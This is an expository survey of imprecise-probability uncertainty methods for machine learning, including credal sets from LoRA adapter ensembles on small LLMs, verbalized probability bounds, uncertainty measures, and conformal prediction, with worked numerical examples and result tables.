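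4. The lower probability of a meaning is the smallest total that any adapter gives to its candidates.
5. Each adapter also leaves some probability for completions that the search never wrote out. The upper probability of a meaning includes all of this unexplored mass, as if every missing completion had that meaning.
6. The model commits if one meaning dominates the others and its lower probability is at least as large as the largest unexplored mass.

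For the Diwali question, the search produces five candidates, and all the adapters classify them as equivalent. The adapters assign their shared meaning a probability between 0.776 and 0.872 and leave between 0.128 and 0.224 unexplored. The interval for this meaning is therefore [0.776, 1], and the model gives the correct answer.

The rule has no adjustable threshold, but on open questions it behaves almost exactly like a fixed threshold of 1/2 on the lower probability. If every adapter gives a meaning more than half of its probability, the rivals and the unexplored mass together have less than half, so the model must answer. It can answer with a lower probability below 1/2 only when the remaining probability is divided among several alternatives. On 2,250 test prompts, the rule and the fixed threshold differed only nine times. A threshold of 1/2 is the right choice if a wrong answer does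 as much harm as a correct one does good, which may not be true in medicine, for example.

### How often the models commit

The experiments tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, three small open-weight models from 2024, on four-option science questions from OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. The models answered 73–91% of the questions, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. Answering the same number of questions, but choosing those where the average of the five adapters' predictions had the lowest entropy, gave an accuracy within two percentage points of this method's in every case.

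Replacing the supporting fact in the OpenBookQA questions reduced the share of questions the models answered from 87–92% to 65–71%. At least 89% of the answers they gave were still correct, so the models could evidently answer many of these questions without the fact.

The effect was much larger on CoQA, a collection of questions about passages, when the researchers replaced the passage:

| | Committed, right passage | Accuracy when committed | Committed, wrong passage | Accuracy when committed |
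|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 47.6% | 96% | 3.6% | 33% |
| Llama | 40.4% | 95% | 3.6% | 22% |
| Qwen | 30.8% | 91% | 7.6% | 32% |

Reaching the high accuracy in the second column meant withholding many correct answers. Llama's best answer was correct on 75% of all the questions with the right passage, so about 60% of the answers it withheld were correct. Much of this withholding was due to the allowance for unwritten completions. Without it, Llama answered 66% of the questions with 90% accuracy, and roughly four in five of the additional answers were correct.

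On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the models answered only 1–6% of the questions that came with a passage. One adapter wrote its answers in lower case while the others capitalised theirs, and the search left about 80% of the probability unexplored. Without passages, the models answered 24–46% of the questions, and 95–96% of those answers were correct.

### Comparison with other uncertainty scores

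Manchingal and colleagues also used the lower probability as an ordinary uncertainty score and measured accuracy on the 80% of questions with the best scores. They compared it with semantic entropy, which samples 16 answers from the model, groups them by meaning and measures how varied the groups are. They also tested Laplace-LoRA, a Bayesian method that puts an approximate posterior over the weights of a single adapter. The TriviaQA questions in this comparison include their passages.

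| | CoQA, Gemma | CoQA, Llama | CoQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Gemma | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 77.5% | 74.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 90.5% | 79.0% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 81.5% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| Five adapters, entropy of the average | 84.5% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Five adapters, lower probability | 85.0% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |

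The lower probability beats semantic entropy by up to 19 points and Laplace-LoRA by up to 9.5. But semantic entropy had to use answers from the original model, which was not fine-tuned. Laplace-LoRA, which uses one fine-tuned adapter, reaches 90% where semantic entropy reaches 72.5%, so much of the 19-point gap probably comes from fine-tuning.

The fairest comparison is with the average of the same five adapters, because both methods then rank the same answers. The average does better than the lower probability in all three TriviaQA columns and worse in all three CoQA columns. Each figure comes from about 200 answers, so one question changes it by about half a point, and only the Qwen differences are larger than two points. Even Qwen's eight-point gain on CoQA shrinks to 3.5 points if mutual information, which measures the adapters' disagreement, replaces the entropy of their average.

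Results were similarly mixed for detecting replaced passages. With Gemma on TriviaQA, the lower probability reached an AUROC of 0.882, against 0.723 for the adapters' mutual information, but with Qwen it reached only 0.791, against 0.836. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that the ensemble itself separates intact from corrupted prompts, and that the credal set mainly contributes the decision rule.

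### What more adapters do

The commitment rate depends partly on how many adapters the developer chooses to train. Adding a member to any ensemble can widen an interval but never narrow it, so for a fixed list of candidates, adding adapters either lowers the number of commitments or leaves it unchanged. On a separate set of CoQA questions, Llama committed to a first token on 39% of questions with two adapters and 27% with five.

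Adding an adapter can still make commitment to a meaning more frequent, because it also changes which answers the search generates and how those answers are grouped. With Gemma, the commitment rate rose from 45% with two adapters to 54% with three, then fell to 49% with five.

Maximality, a less cautious rule, would also be cheap to apply to five adapters and would commit at least as often.

The method's search and grouping steps together take about 12–24 seconds per CoQA question, compared with 2–3 seconds for semantic entropy. The multiple-choice version needs only five passes, each requiring about 10% more computation than a pass through the original model.

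### Asking a model for its bounds

Unlike adapter training, the method in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses only a prompt and doesn't require access to the model's weights. The model is prompted to give the lowest plausible probability and the highest defensible probability for each answer. A program repeats the request until the lower probabilities sum to at most 1. The uncertainty score is the width of the interval between the lower and upper probabilities.

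One of their examples asks which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together, so a probability of 0.5 for "England" could mean that two answers are equally good or that the model lacks the information to answer. An interval of [0.45, 0.55] would suggest the first explanation, and [0.1, 0.9] the second.

To test whether stated intervals behave this way, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini infer a rule for scrambling words from a list of examples. They randomly changed some letters to lower case, which created several acceptable answers. Randomizing the case of more letters raised the model's ordinary stated uncertainty but hardly changed the interval width. Giving the model more examples reduced both the error rate and the width, while ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high. This is good evidence that the interval adds information, at least on an artificial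 task.

The benefit on real questions depends on the model. Yang and colleagues tested two leading models of 2025 on questions with a single correct answer and measured AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones:

| | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated probability | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
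| The same, after listing four answers | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Stated lower and upper probability | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Range of five stated probabilities | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |

With Gemini, stating an interval improves on a single probability by 0.04 to 0.05. With GPT-5, the difference is at most 0.013, about as much as repeated runs vary. Listing four answers first produces part of the gain on MMLU-Pro by itself.

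The stated bounds are also text that the model generates, not the extremes of any known set of distributions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify their assumption that such statements are approximately rational. Someone without access to the weights can still try the method easily, though, because it takes about as much computation as asking for one probability.

### Random sets and the variety of generated text

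In 2025, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin extended random-set networks to language with a model that assigns probabilities to sets of possible next tokens. *XU-RS* examines a simpler version that chooses among the four options in medical exam questions. It builds on two small models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-2-7B, which answered 49.3% and 45.7% of the questions correctly.

Interval width predicted errors less well than the ordinary probability of the chosen answer, with an AUROC of 0.634 against 0.680 for SmolLM3 and 0.598 against 0.671 for Llama. One reason may be the rescaling of the raw masses, which lets unrelated sets change the width of an answer's interval. The raw values needed rescaling on at least 95.8% of the questions.

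*XU-RS* also estimates which tokens in a question affect the width. It moves gradually from the numerical representation of another exam question to that of the original and adds up each token's effect on the width along the way. Setting the top-ranked token's representation to zero changed the width by about 0.04 more than doing the same to a random token. This shows that these tokens affect the width, but not that they are medically relevant.

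The comparison prompt can also distort the explanation. In one artificial case, adding a decisive test result to a prompt reduced the width by 0.48. When the researchers matched the comparison prompt to the original's length, the method explained an increase of 0.003 instead of this reduction.

All these methods need a list of possible answers, which doesn't exist for a task such as writing a story. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) therefore measure how varied the stories are. They took 500 writing prompts, each with ten human stories, and had four models write 100,000 more under five sampling settings. They scored the variety in meaning, vocabulary and grammar for each prompt, then took the convex hull of the scores across prompts. The highest overlap between a model's hull and the human one was 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1.

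These hulls are called credal sets, but they contain variety scores instead of probability distributions, so they give no bounds on any probability. The models, which include GPT-2, are also outdated.

### Errors that every adapter shares

Five adapters can show how much an answer depends on fine-tuning, but they all start from the same base model. If that model learned something false and fine-tuning doesn't correct it, all five adapters will give the false answer a high probability, and the interval will be narrow. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that no rule based on the adapters alone can detect such an error.

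On TriviaQA without passages, where the answers have to come from the model itself, 4–5% of the committed answers were wrong. With the CoQA passages replaced, the three models still committed to 37 answers in total, and 26 were wrong. The adapters may have agreed because they all received the same misleading passage.

The multiple-choice intervals have the same weakness. Manchingal and colleagues grouped the questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval, and in 24 of 30 groups the accuracy was inside the group's average interval. This test was fairly easy to pass, because the average width across groups was more than 0.4. In the other six groups, accuracy was below the lower bound. Five of those six were from ARC-Challenge, which the adapters had not been trained on. In Qwen's most confident group of ARC questions, the average lower bound was 0.96, but only 94% of the answers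 were correct.

The base model's safety training also affects agreement. Gemma committed on 97% of 250 harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones, and every commitment on a harmful request was to a refusal. A high lower probability therefore doesn't indicate that a request is safe to answer.

Using different base models should reveal more errors than using several adapters on one model. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano together on the word-scrambling task, and the range of the three models' probabilities was a much better uncertainty score than their average. But all three models come from OpenAI, and models trained on similar text can repeat the same popular misconceptions. A more direct test would use questions that one base model gets confidently wrong and measure how much the interval widens when adapters are added and when other base models are added.

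## Measuring how much uncertainty a prediction contains

A credal set for three classes is an area inside a triangle, and a second-order distribution spreads weight over the same triangle. Such predictions have no natural order, but a system that withholds its most uncertain answers has to rank them, as does an active learning system, which selects the examples that people should label next. Designers therefore reduce each prediction to a single number. For active learning, this number should measure only epistemic uncertainty, because another label won't help with a photograph that is too blurred for anyone to recognise.

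### What the number should do

Researchers test uncertainty measures on practical tasks and also list properties, or axioms, that the measures should have. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be zero for a single distribution and should never fall when a credal set grows. It should also have a finite maximum and change continuously, so that a tiny change in the prediction can't make it jump.

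Many researchers also want total uncertainty to be the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. The total should not be zero for every single distribution, because aleatoric uncertainty can remain. For a single distribution, the usual measure is entropy:

H(p) = −[p(1) × log₂ p(1) + … + p(K) × log₂ p(K)]

Entropy is 0 when one class is certain. It is highest, at log₂ K bits, when all K classes are equally probable, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit.

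Other axioms cover predictions about two things at once, such as the animal in a photograph and the weather. The joint uncertainty should not exceed the sum of the separate uncertainties, and should equal it when the two things are independent. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) consider these axioms less relevant to a classifier that predicts one label.

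### Scores for a second-order distribution

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the standard way to split the uncertainty of an ensemble or a Bayesian network:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. In the three-network example, the networks' predictions have entropies of 1.219, 1.581 and 1.540 bits, which average 1.447. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1.553 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.11 bits. If one of the three networks were right, learning which one would reduce the entropy by this amount on average.

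Label-wise variance is the corresponding gain in squared error. It is the sum of the variances of the networks' probabilities for each class. For the three classes, the variances are 0.0073, 0.0054 and 0.0234, for a total of 0.036. Class 3 contributes almost two thirds of this, which a single entropy figure would not show.

The Wasserstein distance is the average amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make all the predictions identical. For the three networks, matching network B's prediction requires the least movement. Network A would have to move 0.29 and network C 0.08, so the distance is (0.29 + 0 + 0.08)/3 = 0.123. Wang and colleagues give the formula with a sum, which here is 0.37, instead of an average. This doesn't change how inputs rank as long as they all have the same number of predictions.

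### Scores for a credal set

The most common score for a credal set, and the one the credal wrapper uses, is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. In the interval credal set for the three networks, the distribution (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) has the highest entropy, 1.583 bits, and network A's prediction has the lowest, 1.219 bits. The difference is about 0.36 bits.

Chau, Caprio and Muandet define maximum mean imprecision for a wide range of models. For classification, their usual version is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. In the example, the widest interval for a single class is [0.05, 0.40], for class 3, so the score is 0.35. No pair of classes has a wider interval, because each pair's interval is as wide as that of the class it leaves out.

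The generalised Hartley measure starts from Ralph Hartley's 1928 rule that a list of n possibilities contains log₂ n bits of uncertainty. It applies the rule to every set of classes and weights each result by the set's mass. The mass of a set is its lower probability minus the masses of all the smaller sets inside it:

| Set of classes | Lower probability | Mass | log₂ of its size |
|---|---|---|---|
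| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.585 |

The measure is 0.39 × 1 − 0.02 × 1.585, or about 0.36 bits.

The negative mass is correct. The single classes take up 0.63 of the probability, which leaves 0.37, but the pairs need 0.39 to reach their lower probabilities. Matching every lower probability at once therefore requires a correction of −0.02. The lower probabilities of the pairs come from different distributions, since network C gives "class 1 or 2" its lowest probability and network A gives the other two pairs theirs. With three classes, the correction is negative whenever the midpoints of the class intervals sum to less than 1, and here they sum to 0.99. In a random-set network, which starts from the masses, a negative mass would be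 an error to repair.

The volume of a credal set is its area when there are three classes. The table compares the four scores for the two credal sets from the three networks and for the set of all distributions:

| Score | Convex hull | Interval credal set | All distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | 0.362 | 0.363 | 1.585 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.358 | 0.358 | 1.585 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 |
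| Share of the triangle's area | 1.7% | 6.8% | 100% |

Scores other than area barely distinguish the convex hull from the interval credal set. The generalised Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision use only lower and upper probabilities, which are identical for the two sets when there are three classes. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) criticise maximum mean imprecision for this in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, and the interval set's extra area matters when choosing a class.

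### Different sets, equal entropy differences

The entropy difference can be nearly the same for a narrow set and a very wide one. With two classes, it is 0.119 bits if the probability of class 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.118 bits if that probability is between 0 and 0.016, an interval one twenty-fifth as wide. Entropy changes very quickly near certainty and slowly around 1/2, so a small disagreement between two confident networks can produce as large an entropy difference as a large disagreement between two uncertain ones.

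The score is also the same for the intervals [0, 0.5] and [0, 1], because both contain a distribution with an entropy of 0 and one with an entropy of 1 bit. Learning that class 1 is not the more probable class therefore doesn't reduce the score.

Chau, Caprio and Muandet also write that the entropy difference fails to grow with the set. This is wrong for nested credal sets, because adding distributions can only raise the highest entropy or lower the lowest. The more serious complaint, which González-García and colleagues repeat, is that subtracting one entropy from the other gives a quantity with no clear meaning of its own.

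### Why volume fails with many classes

With two classes, the volume of a credal set is the width of its interval, which is a sensible measure of uncertainty. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) show in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure* that volume is less meaningful with more classes.

With three classes, the convex hull of two networks' predictions is a line segment, so its area is zero even if one network is certain of class 1 and the other is certain of class 2. In general, the hull has no volume unless there are at least as many networks as classes. An ensemble of ten networks would therefore always score zero on data with 100 classes.

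The interval credal set usually has nonzero volume, but its volume is zero if even one class has an exact probability. Volume also shrinks fast as classes are added. A set half as wide in every direction as the set of all distributions has 1/4 of that set's volume with three classes, 1/512 with ten and less than 10⁻²⁹ with 100.

### The cost of checking every subset

The generalised Hartley measure has better properties. According to Chau, Caprio and Muandet, it satisfies all six axioms they consider. But it is hard to compute because K classes form 2^K subsets. For 20 classes, there are more than a million subsets, and computing their masses directly from the lower probabilities takes about 3.5 billion steps per input. For 100 classes, this computation is infeasible.

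Maximum mean imprecision also compares up to 2^K events, but Chau, Caprio and Muandet prove an upper bound that needs only one number per class:

maximum mean imprecision ≤ 1 − the sum of the lower probabilities of the classes

For the three networks, this bound is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, close to the exact score of 0.35. Every distribution in the credal set gives the classes at least 0.36, 0.22 and 0.05, so only the remaining 0.37 can vary. A larger set contains every way of dividing that 0.37 among the classes, and its gap for any single class is exactly 0.37. The credal set lies inside this larger set, so its score can't be higher. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, the unassigned probability can be divided in any way, so the bound is exact and equals the interval width, s / (N + s).

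The bound can be much looser for the convex hull of an ensemble. Suppose ten networks classify an input into ten classes. Network i gives class i a probability of 0.05, the next class 0.15, and the other eight 0.10 each, with class 1 following class 10. The total variation distance between any two networks' predictions is 0.10, which is also the hull's maximum mean imprecision. The lower probabilities are all 0.05, so the bound is 0.50. For the interval credal set, 0.50 is the exact value, because the set contains distributions that give five classes 0.15 each and the other five 0.05 each. The choice between the two credal sets can therefore change the score by a factor of five with ten classes, although it made no difference in the example with three.

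### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Mutual information takes little computation, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it measures conflict instead of ignorance. One of their examples compares two second-order distributions for a two-class problem, which can be pictured as coins. The first describes the untossed coin and gives equal weight to every possible chance of heads. The second describes a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2.

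The average prediction is 1/2 for both coins, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Mutual information is 0.28 bits for the untossed coin and 1 bit, the maximum, for the trick coin. This seems backwards, since we know that the trick coin always lands the same way and know nothing about the untossed coin.

A defender of mutual information can reply that its ranking is right for deciding which coin to toss, because one toss reveals everything about the trick coin. Even learning the untossed coin's exact bias would usually leave a lot of uncertainty about its next toss. Mutual information is therefore a good measure of what we could gain from learning the true probabilities, but not of how many possibilities remain open.

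Wimmer and colleagues also propose that the score should stay the same when a second-order distribution moves without changing its spread. Mutual information violates this axiom. It is 0.03 bits when two networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, but 0.09 bits when they give 0.01 and 0.21, which are equally far apart. The published example is less convincing. It gives 0.04 bits for a uniform distribution over [0.3, 0.7] and 0.08 bits for one over [0.45, 0.85], but the second value should also be about 0.04.

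Another of their criticisms seems mistaken. They write that mutual information can fall when the candidates spread out around the same average prediction. This is impossible, because mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, and such a spread leaves the first unchanged and can only lower the second. Their example also changes the average prediction from 0.70 to 0.50.

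One response is to compare the predictions in pairs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, over all ordered pairs of networks. For the three networks, this average is 0.26 bits, more than twice the mutual information. However, the average has no upper limit, and it would be infinite if network A had given class 3 a probability of exactly zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem because it is at most 1 bit for any pair.

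### Measuring distances instead of entropies

González-García and colleagues replace entropy with the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. They define three scores:

- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the highest lower probability of any class.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the most probable class. Each distribution in the credal set has its own value, so the result is a range.
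- Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between two distributions in the set.

For the three networks, total uncertainty is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which is also the highest probability of error for the gamma-maximin choice, class 1. Aleatoric uncertainty runs from 0.45, if network A is right, to 0.64, if network B is right. The largest distance is 0.35, between networks A and C, so epistemic uncertainty is half that, 0.175.

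The epistemic score is half the maximum mean imprecision. When the set is the convex hull of the networks' predictions, the largest distance is between two of those predictions, so an ensemble of ten needs only 45 comparisons, however many classes there are. Unlike mutual information, the score stays the same when the whole set moves without changing shape. In tests on 59 datasets with at most ten classes, computing the score took an average of 0.004 seconds per test set, compared with about 9 seconds for either the entropy difference or the generalised Hartley measure.

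One bad network can ruin these scores. González-García and colleagues added a model to their ensemble that predicted the same class with certainty for every image. Total uncertainty was close to 1 for almost every image, and the few with lower scores were the ones on which the good networks were less confident. Withholding the most uncertain answers therefore lowered accuracy.

For example, suppose nine networks give a clear photograph of a cat a 98% probability of "cat" and 2% of "dog", while a broken tenth network always answers "dog" with certainty. The lower probabilities are 0 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog", so total uncertainty is 0.98 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.49. If the nine networks instead give an ambiguous photograph 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", total uncertainty is only 0.60 and epistemic uncertainty only 0.30.

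González-García and colleagues attribute the problem to the credal set rather than their scores, but acknowledge that their scores may be more sensitive than others to such a set. Their explanation is fair, but averaging the predictions does not always help. In the example, mutual information is also higher for the clear photograph, at 0.40 bits compared with 0.12 for the other. The entropy of the average prediction ranks the photographs correctly, at 0.52 bits for the clear one and 1.00 for the other. Discarding the prediction farthest from the mean, as in credal ensembling, would also solve the problem here.

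### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The distance-based aleatoric and epistemic scores don't sum to the total score. For the three networks, even the lowest aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic score is 0.80, more than the total of 0.64. With two classes, this sum would equal the total. González-García and colleagues deliberately gave up a general additive split, and there is a good argument for doing so.

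The usual split of the untossed coin's 1 bit of total uncertainty is 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic. But the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0 if the coin has two heads and 1 bit if it is fair. The figure of 0.72 comes entirely from the assumption that all biases are equally likely.

Credal scores have the opposite problem. For the set of all distributions over heads and tails, total uncertainty, measured by the highest entropy, is 1 bit, and epistemic uncertainty, measured by the generalised Hartley measure, is also 1 bit. If the total is the sum of the epistemic and aleatoric parts, aleatoric uncertainty is zero, although the coin may be fair. Wimmer and colleagues point out that an additive split leaves nothing for the aleatoric part whenever the total and the epistemic part both start at the same maximum. They suggest treating the remainder as, at best, a lower bound on aleatoric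 uncertainty.

The evidence supports neither figure, and a range better reflects what is known. The distance-based aleatoric score for the untossed coin runs from 0, for a coin with two heads, to 0.5, for a fair one. Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale likewise conclude in their 2026 slides that no additive split gives all three measures good properties.

The same problem appeared in experiments on older networks. In 2022, Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of their training data. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. It should not have, because the noise in the images did not depend on the size of the training set. The researchers also trained networks on rectangles and then showed them irregular polygons. With a Bayesian approximation, almost all the extra uncertainty was classed as lack of knowledge, while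 with a deep ensemble the estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose.

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker, 2022) starts from credal sets and also finds it difficult to split total uncertainty soundly, so the difficulty is not unique to mutual information.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared models' estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with reference values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It estimated the true aleatoric uncertainty from people's votes on the labels. The reference values for the two kinds were positively correlated, so even accurate estimates would be correlated to some degree. But the models' two estimates were considerably more correlated than the reference values, including on mildly corrupted images. The two estimates may therefore rank images in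 much the same order.

Part of the reason is probably that both estimates come from the same predictions. When all the networks give one class a probability of 0.99, the average entropy and the mutual information are both close to zero. Both can be large only when some networks are unsure or disagree. A mixture of easy and hard photographs will therefore produce a correlation even if the two estimates differ on the hard ones.

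Experimenters can separate the kinds of uncertainty better when they can change one at a time, as Yang and colleagues did in the word-scrambling test with GPT-5-mini. Their result is more recent and more encouraging than those for images, but the test had a known source of randomness and a rule that the model could infer from examples. Experimenters don't have this control with ordinary photographs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls the entropy split a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

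## Conformal prediction and the credal set it implies

The credal sets from ensembles and single networks come with no guarantee about how often they contain the truth. Conformal prediction takes any trained model and returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the method in a 2005 book, and later work showed that its output also defines a credal set.

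### A p-value for every label

The method needs a nonconformity score, which is high when a label fits an input badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that a classifier gives the label. In split conformal prediction, the cheaper and more widely used version, the developer also sets aside n labelled calibration examples that played no part in training, and computes the score of each one's true label. For a new input, each candidate label then gets a p-value:

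p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means few true labels fit as badly as this candidate. The conformal region contains every label whose p-value is above α, the error rate the user will accept.

Suppose there are nine calibration photographs, with scores of 0.32, 0.38, 0.45, 0.50, 0.58, 0.65, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.88. The classifier gives a new photograph a 70% probability of showing a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a fox:

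| Label | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.30 | 9 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.80 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Fox | 0.90 | 0 | 0.1 |

With α = 0.1, the region is "cat or dog". It leaves out "fox", whose p-value equals α but doesn't exceed it. The p-values are not probabilities of the labels, and here they sum to 1.5.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this condition, but it can fail if the new photographs come from somewhere else. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give several proofs. For the split version, the argument is short:

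1. The scoring rule was fixed before anyone used the calibration data, so the n + 1 true-label scores are exchangeable too.
2. The new example's score is therefore equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores.
3. The true label's p-value is α or less only if its score is among the k highest, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down.
4. The probability of that is at most k / (n + 1), which is at most α.

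In the example, the region misses the true label only if that label has the highest of the ten scores, which happens at most one time in ten. Even a bad classifier gets 90% label coverage, but with larger regions.

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets and over inputs. With only nine calibration examples, about 13% of calibration sets would lead to regions that contain the true label less than 80% of the time. A larger calibration set mostly removes this variation, but it doesn't remove differences in coverage between inputs.

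Suppose 95% of photographs are clear and 5% are too blurred to tell which animal they show, with cats and dogs equally common in both groups. The classifier assigns 99% probability to the right label on every clear photograph and to "cat" on every blurred one. With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.1, every region contains only the label with the highest probability. Label coverage is 97.5% overall and 50% on the blurred photographs.

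### The credal set behind the region

Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, treat the p-values as a plausibility curve. They set the upper probability of an event to the highest p-value of any label in it. The lower probability is then 1 minus the highest p-value outside the event. For the new photograph, this gives:

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
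|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fox | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cat or dog | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cat or fox | 0.6 | 1 |
| Dog or fox | 0 | 0.4 |

The credal set contains every distribution that gives "fox" a probability of at most 0.1 and "dog or fox" at most 0.4. Such upper probabilities are called consonant plausibility functions, and they require some label to have a p-value of 1. Otherwise the event "any label" would have an upper probability below 1, which no distribution could satisfy.

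When the highest p-value is below 1, the usual remedy is to raise it to 1 and leave the others alone. This can hide a useful sign that something is wrong. If a strange photograph has p-values of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, its region at α = 0.1 is empty, but after the adjustment the first label's lower probability is 0.98. It is therefore sensible to report the original maximum as well.

With this construction, the guarantee covers events as well as regions. Cella and Martin prove that, in at most a fraction α of predictions, an event gets an upper probability of α or less and still turns out to be true. This holds because, if such an event contains the true label, that label's p-value is also α or less. They suspect that no single predictive distribution can achieve this without depending on the unknown true distribution, but they could not prove it.

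They also compared conformal prediction with a Bayesian method in simulations with 100 two-dimensional observations and a target of 95% coverage. When the data were normal, as the Bayesian method assumed, both methods had coverage close to the target, and the conformal regions were only 4% larger. With heavier-tailed data, Bayesian coverage fell to 91.7%. Conformal coverage was 94.8%, but the regions were 58% larger than the Bayesian ones.

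### Regions of high lower probability

Statisticians often summarise a single distribution by its highest density region, the smallest set with a probability of at least 1 − α. For a credal set, the imprecise highest density region is the smallest set with a lower probability of at least 1 − α. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* that the conformal region equals the imprecise highest density region of the credal set that the p-values define. They assume that the data are exchangeable under one unchanging distribution and that the highest p-value is 1.

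In the example, "cat or dog" has a lower probability of 0.9, and no smaller set reaches 0.9. In general, an event has a lower probability of at least 1 − α exactly when every label outside it has a p-value of α or less. Such an event must contain every label with a p-value above α, so the smallest one is the conformal region.

The 2025 definition requires a lower probability of exactly 1 − α, but with a finite list of labels there may be no event that has it. At α = 0.2 the region is again "cat or dog", with a lower probability of 0.9, and no event in the table has a lower probability of exactly 0.8. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by requiring at least 1 − α, and extends the theorem to split conformal prediction. It also shows that the credal set can be recovered from the regions at all levels of α. The set therefore contains no information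 beyond the p-values.

### Belief about this input, or a frequency?

The credal set can exclude the true label distribution for a particular photograph, so it can't be read as a range of plausible distributions for that photograph. The label "dog" has a p-value of about 0.025 on every photograph that the classifier calls a cat, so the credal set gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.975, but for a blurred photograph the true probability is 0.5.

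The bound for "cat" is too high even on average. The classifier labels 52.5% of all photographs "cat", including the 2.5% that are dogs mislabeled as cats. So 4.8% of the photographs with this credal set show dogs, although the upper probability of "dog" is 2.5%. Cella and Martin's guarantee still holds, because it limits the share of all predictions in which an event has a low upper probability and is also true. It doesn't limit how often the event is true among only the predictions that give it a low upper probability.

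If someone could identify the blurred photographs and calibrate on them separately, the upper probability of "dog" would rise to about 0.5. But this requires knowing in advance which groups of inputs matter.

An example from Caprio and colleagues raises a different doubt. There are no inputs in it, only 100 observations of three labels, and the nonconformity score is 1 minus a label's observed frequency. The p-values are 21/101 for A, 51/101 for B and 1 for C. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1 gives much narrower intervals for the same counts:

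| Label | Observations | Conformal interval | Imprecise Dirichlet interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0–0.208 | 0.198–0.208 |
| B | 30 | 0–0.505 | 0.297–0.307 |
| C | 50 | 0.495–1 | 0.495–0.505 |

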